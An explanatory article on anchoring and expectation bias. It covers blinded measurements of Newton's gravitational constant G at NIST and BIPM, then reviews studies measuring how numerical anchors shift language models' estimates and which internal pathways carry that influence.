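force = G × first mass × second mass ÷ (distance between them)²

Gravity is so weak that the pull between objects in a laboratory is very hard to measure. Rothleitner and Schlamminger's 2017 review, *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*, describes G as the fundamental constant with the largest uncertainty and says that measurements of it fail to converge. This is so even though every researcher in the field knows the recommended value.

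Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, analysed the 16 results behind the recommended value of G and found that their uncertainties would have to be about 3.5 times as large to account for the disagreement between them. CODATA, the committee that recommends the value, already multiplies the uncertainties by 3.9. The measurements of G are therefore a clear case of overconfidence, with little sign that laboratories followed one another's results.

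A laboratory could still anchor on its own earlier result. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France measured G with a balance and later with a rebuilt version of it. The earlier balance gave 6.67565 and 6.67553 by two methods, and the rebuilt one gave a combined value of 6.67554 (all values of G are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). These values agree very closely, but the average of the other 15 results is lower, at 6.67423. The researchers may have stopped looking for errors once they matched their earlier result, but a fault present in both balances would have had the same effect.

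### A secret number in an envelope

In 2016, the French laboratory sent its balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Stephan Schlamminger's team repeated the experiment. He hoped to get the French result, and worried that this hope would influence him. He explains in Lea's *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics* (2026) that people may subconsciously stop when a measurement agrees with what they expect.

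He responded by using blinding, which means hiding a result, or a number needed to calculate it, until the researchers have finalized their analysis. According to NIST, his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope.

This works because researchers use Newton's law to calculate G, dividing the measured force by the masses. If one set of masses is recorded as 0.1% lighter than it is, G comes out 0.1% too high. With a true G of 6.674, the team would see about 6.681. They could still compare Monday's run with Tuesday's, or test whether temperature made a difference, because the secret number affects those runs equally, but they couldn't tell whether a correction brought them closer to the French value.

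In 2022, Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a gas pressure effect had hampered the earlier measurements. Had he known in 2022 that his result matched the French one, he might have worried less about the traces of air left in the vacuum chamber. Nobody can know whether he would have ignored the effect, but blinding removed the temptation to do so.

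He opened the envelope at a conference in Colorado on 11 July 2024. He already knew that the secret number had to be large and negative to give the result he expected. The number was negative but too large, and G came out below the French value.

The journal *Metrologia* published the result in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives it as 6.67387 ± 0.00038. NIST describes this as 0.0235% below the French result, though it is 0.025% below the value CODATA uses for that result, 6.67554 ± 0.00016. If the two experiments' errors are independent, the difference is about four times their combined uncertainty. The new result is only 0.0064% below the recommended value of 6.67430, a difference about equal to their combined uncertainty.

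Because the measurement was blinded, Schlamminger's hope did not determine the result, but this doesn't show that expectations had determined the French team's result. As well as hiding the masses, the NIST team changed parts of the equipment and worked in a new location, and any of these differences could have affected its measurement.

### What blinding leaves untouched

Blinding can't remove a fault that nobody has found. NIST measured G in four ways, with copper or sapphire masses, and either let the balance turn freely or held it still with an electric voltage. Kumar lists the four results:

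| Masses | Balance | G |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Held still | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 |
| Copper | Free to turn | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 |
| Sapphire | Held still | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 |
| Sapphire | Free to turn | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 |

NIST's announcement calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical, but the highest and lowest values differ by 0.00138, almost as much as the new result differs from the French one. Kumar calculates that the four uncertainties would have to be 2.9 times as large to account for the disagreement, close to the factor for the older measurements. The NIST team's final uncertainty of 0.00038 is larger than three of the four separate ones, so it allows for some of the disagreement.

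Kumar suggests that a small twist of constant size affects the balance in one of its two modes. The gravitational pull on the balance was less than half as strong with sapphire as with copper, so the same extra twist would distort the sapphire result more than twice as much. The twist would make the two modes' results differ by 61 parts per million for copper and 137 for sapphire, and the actual differences are 57 and 150. The fit is good, but it rests on four data points whose errors Kumar treats as independent. Moving the masses closer or further apart would test the explanation, because the distortion should shrink as the gravitational pull grows.

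In Hunt's *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, Ian Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who did not take part in the research, also says that tiny undiscovered effects are much more likely than unknown physics to have biased some of the results. Blinding makes researchers more willing to keep looking for such effects, but it doesn't help them work out where to look.

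The secret number also stops protecting against the wish to agree with other results once the envelope is open. The NIST team spent almost two more years on the analysis, knowing how far their result was from the French and recommended values. NIST's publication database has an abstract for Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues' *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (2026) that gives G as 6.67366 ± 0.00020, not 6.67387 ± 0.00038. This may come from an earlier draft. If so, the team changed the value after opening the envelope, since nobody could have known the true result before then. The change brought the value closer to both older ones and almost doubled the uncertainty. The larger uncertainty looks wise, given how much the four results disagree, and there may have been good reasons for the new value too.

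The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab in the United States kept its result hidden for longer. An outsider changed the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six groups analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret shift. The groups removed their own shifts and compared results while the clock's true rate was still secret, and learned that rate only after deciding to publish.

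## Language models: the same experiments on a different kind of judge

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. An anchoring task is a written question that asks for a number, so researchers can give a model the same words that psychologists give people.

Researchers can start a new conversation with a language model for each question, so the same model can answer with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor. The physicists of the 1930s could not be tested this way, because nobody could make them forget the accepted speed of light before they measured it again.

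Early studies found anchoring in several models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave high and low hints to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In 151 of 162 comparisons, answers were higher after the high hint than after the low one. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a pricing experiment, reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other three models it tested gave the same price in all 20 runs, whatever the anchor. Twenty identical answers from one model amount to one answer, so they are much weaker evidence than answers from 20 people.

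### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested five newer models on 50 factual questions, 20 of them newly written. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. For a river 2,340 miles long, the anchors would be 3,510 and 1,560 miles.

The anchors are equally far from the truth as ratios, so Jhang measured the shift in ratios too, using natural logarithms (ln):

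log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose a model answers 2,700 miles after the high anchor and 1,800 after the low one. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, and ln(1.5) is 0.405. The anchors differ by a factor of 2.25, and ln(2.25) is 0.811. The index is 0.405 ÷ 0.811, or 0.5. This index is calculated like the ordinary one, but with ratios instead of differences.

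Jhang presented the same anchors in two ways. In the irrelevant version, the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to say whether the true value was higher or lower. In the informative version, the number came from a "reliable reference source". The table gives the average index for each, and the share of answers that each model already knew in a trial round without anchors:

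| Model | Answers known | Random number | "Reliable" source | Random number, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 | 0.34 |

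Random numbers had little or no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the same numbers had a large effect when they came from a source described as reliable. This is roughly how a person would behave if they treated anchors as hints and weighted each hint by how reliable its source was.

Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol probably relied too much on the source. If it could also answer 80% of the main questions correctly, and only its estimates for the other 20% changed with the anchor, those would need an average index above 2 to produce an overall index of 0.43. Their estimates would then be more than twice as far apart as the anchors. More likely, the model changed some correct answers when the source contradicted them.

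The results for the last two models are too erratic to interpret. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 2.24. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 across questions, and an index of 4.4 means two answers differ by a factor of about 35. A few extreme answers could therefore have produced much of the average.

Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. This did not reliably reduce anchoring. The only preregistered test of the change in the index was for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had almost no anchoring to remove. Qwen3-8B's index fell by 0.61, but the interval for that change runs from −1.99 to 0.77. All five estimates also came from a single response after one anchor, so averaging them could not cancel an influence they shared.

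### A shoplifter and two dice

In October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested a model called Jev (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*). Jev gives a probability for each of a set of options instead of writing text. The prompt gave the total of two dice in one irrelevant statement, then described a shoplifting case and asked for a sentence between 3 and 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12 and averaged the possible sentences, weighting each by the probability Jev gave it.

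The average sentence was 6.248 months after a total of 3 and 6.550 after a total of 9. The difference is about nine days, and the anchoring index is 0.302 ÷ 6, or 0.05. The index for the junior lawyers who rolled loaded dice was 0.42, calculated from the more precise averages of 5.28 and 7.81 months.

However, the lawyers had to treat their dice total as the prosecutor's demand and compare it with the right sentence. Jev's dice were an incidental anchor, a kind that has little or no effect on people. Jev's confidence was also low, averaging 17.6% at most, which means it spread its probabilities over many possible sentences. That tends to keep the average near the middle of the scale, whatever the anchor.

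The difference between the totals of 3 and 9 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 0.287 to 0.318 months. But thousands of responses to one case can't show how Jev would respond to another.

### The probability of every answer

A person in an anchoring experiment gives one estimate, and researchers can't see how likely the person was to give a different one. A language model calculates probabilities for possible continuations before it produces an answer, and researchers can read these probabilities in models whose inner workings are public.

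Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small, older models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, Phi-2, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. He adapted the United Nations question to ask about other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. The anchors were 10 and 65, or another pair 55 points apart, such as 35 and 90. For each question, he calculated the probability each model gave to every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%.

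He summarised these probabilities as an expected value, the sum of each answer multiplied by its probability. For example, if a model gives the answer 10 a probability of 0.75 and the answer 50 a probability of 0.25, the expected value is 7.5 + 12.5 = 20.

With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. The shift was 0.13 of the distance between the anchors for the models and 0.36 for people. The comparison is rough because the models answered several questions and the people answered one.

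The models also differed in how widely their probabilities were spread, which an average doesn't show. After the anchor of 65, Llama-2-7B's expected value was between 61 and 66 on all five questions, although the true percentages differ. Its standard deviation was only about 5 to 15 points, so it seems to have mostly repeated the anchor. GPT-2's expected values were between 50 and 58, but its standard deviation was almost 30 points, about what it would be if all 101 answers were equally likely. GPT-2 didn't strongly favor any answer, and the anchor only shifted its probabilities slightly.

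### Following the anchor through the model

Researchers can also change a model's internal calculations and see what happens to its answer. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) did this in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* to find which parts of a model carry the anchor's influence. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

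The researchers took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers, including the true value and both anchors. In one question, the true value was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine contained one of the anchors or, in the control version, a string of Xs.

The instruction-trained Qwen model moved the most. Its expected value shifted by 14% of the range of answers towards the low anchor and 20% towards the high anchor. Since the answers ran from one anchor to the other, adding these shifts gives an index of about 0.34. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for the Llama model without instruction training.

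A model of this kind has many components that pass information to one another along pathways. Owusu and colleagues first estimated how much each pathway contributed to making the anchor more likely relative to the correct answer. They then ran the control question, kept the highest-ranked pathways unchanged, and replaced everything else with values from the run with the anchor. If the correct answer remained more likely than the anchor, those pathways must carry much of the anchor's influence.

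Their best method for selecting pathways recovered between 92% and 97% of the correct answer's lost lead, averaged over selections of different sizes. Selecting whole components recovered only 36% to 71%, partly because pathways are smaller units, so researchers can leave out more irrelevant material.

About two thirds of the top 5% of pathways were the same for low and high anchors, and the pathways chosen for one anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction training made a bigger difference than switching anchors did. For low anchors, the top 5% of pathways in the original Qwen model recovered 92% of the lead, but the top 5% from its instruction-trained version recovered only 29% when the researchers tested them in the original.

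These pathways may not be specific to anchoring. The control question had no number in the slot-machine sentence, and the anchor was always one of the possible answers, so the same pathways might link any number in a question to a matching answer. A control with a number that was not among the possible answers would help to distinguish anchoring from this kind of matching.

### Unsure but right

Owusu and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Owusu and Feldman found that anchors influence models more when the models have low confidence in their answers, even if those answers are accurate. Owusu and Feldman also found that confident models could resist an anchor even when their answers were wrong.

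Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. Suppose an anchor makes one answer five times as likely relative to all the others (the numbers are invented):

| | Correct answer, before → after | Anchor, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure model | 30% → 21% | 10% → 36% |
| Confident model | 95% → 91% | 1% → 5% |

Both models initially favour the correct answer, and the anchor is equally strong for both, but only the unsure model switches to the anchor. The confident model hardly changes, and it would have changed just as little if the answer it favoured had been wrong.

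The finding also fits the formula for combining a hint with one's own estimate, in which being uncertain matters but being right does not.

### Questions that models may have read before

The wheel of fortune experiment probably appears many times in language models' training text, which includes books and articles on psychology. A model that answers 25% after the anchor 10 and 45% after the anchor 65 may be repeating the published result. Valencia-Clavijo therefore used the original question only as a check and left it out of his averages.

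His results suggest that memory of the original question doesn't explain most of the shifts. With anchors of 10 and 65, the original question produced a larger shift than any of the five new ones in Llama-2-7B and GPT-Neo-125M, but a smaller shift than any of them in GPT-2 and Falcon-RW-1B. The shifts varied widely in Llama-2-7B, where the expected value rose from 0.1% to 63% on the original question, while shifts on the new ones ranged from −6 to 46 points.

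Familiar questions can also hide a bias. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known problem about whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Jev answered correctly all 500 times, but it answered wrongly all 500 times on an adapted version with the same logic. If the researchers had used only the famous version, they would have concluded that Jev didn't make this mistake.

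New questions are therefore necessary. Jhang's 20 solve only part of the problem, because a model may have learned from its training text that estimates in this kind of experiment follow the number mentioned first.

### Similar answers from a different process

Even with new questions, a model that gives the same answers as people may not reach them in the same way, as Valencia-Clavijo points out about his own results.

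The models show that anchoring can occur without insufficient adjustment, although people may still stop adjusting too early. When a model answers with a single letter, the question passes through a fixed number of layers, 28 in the Qwen models and 32 in the Llama models. The model can't stop early, yet its answers still move towards the anchor.

Models that reason at length before answering are more like a person who adjusts in steps. In Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an index of 0.22 for the "reliable" source with low reasoning and 0.01 with high reasoning. More reasoning could have moved the estimates further from the anchor, as the adjustment account predicts, or it could have helped the model work out the true value without starting from the anchor. The written reasoning might help distinguish these explanations, if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

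None of these experiments tests selective accessibility, because they didn't measure whether the anchor brought matching facts to mind. Language models allow a more sensitive version of Bahník's test, in which people named one example after seeing an anchor. Researchers could ask a model to compare the price of German cars with a high or a low number, then read the probability that it would name a Mercedes, a Volkswagen or any other make. This would reveal even a small change, whereas a person's single example reveals a change only if it is large enough to alter their first choice. If the high number made the model more likely to name expensive cars, that would show that the mechanism can work in a language model, but experiments with people would still be needed to show whether it works in them.
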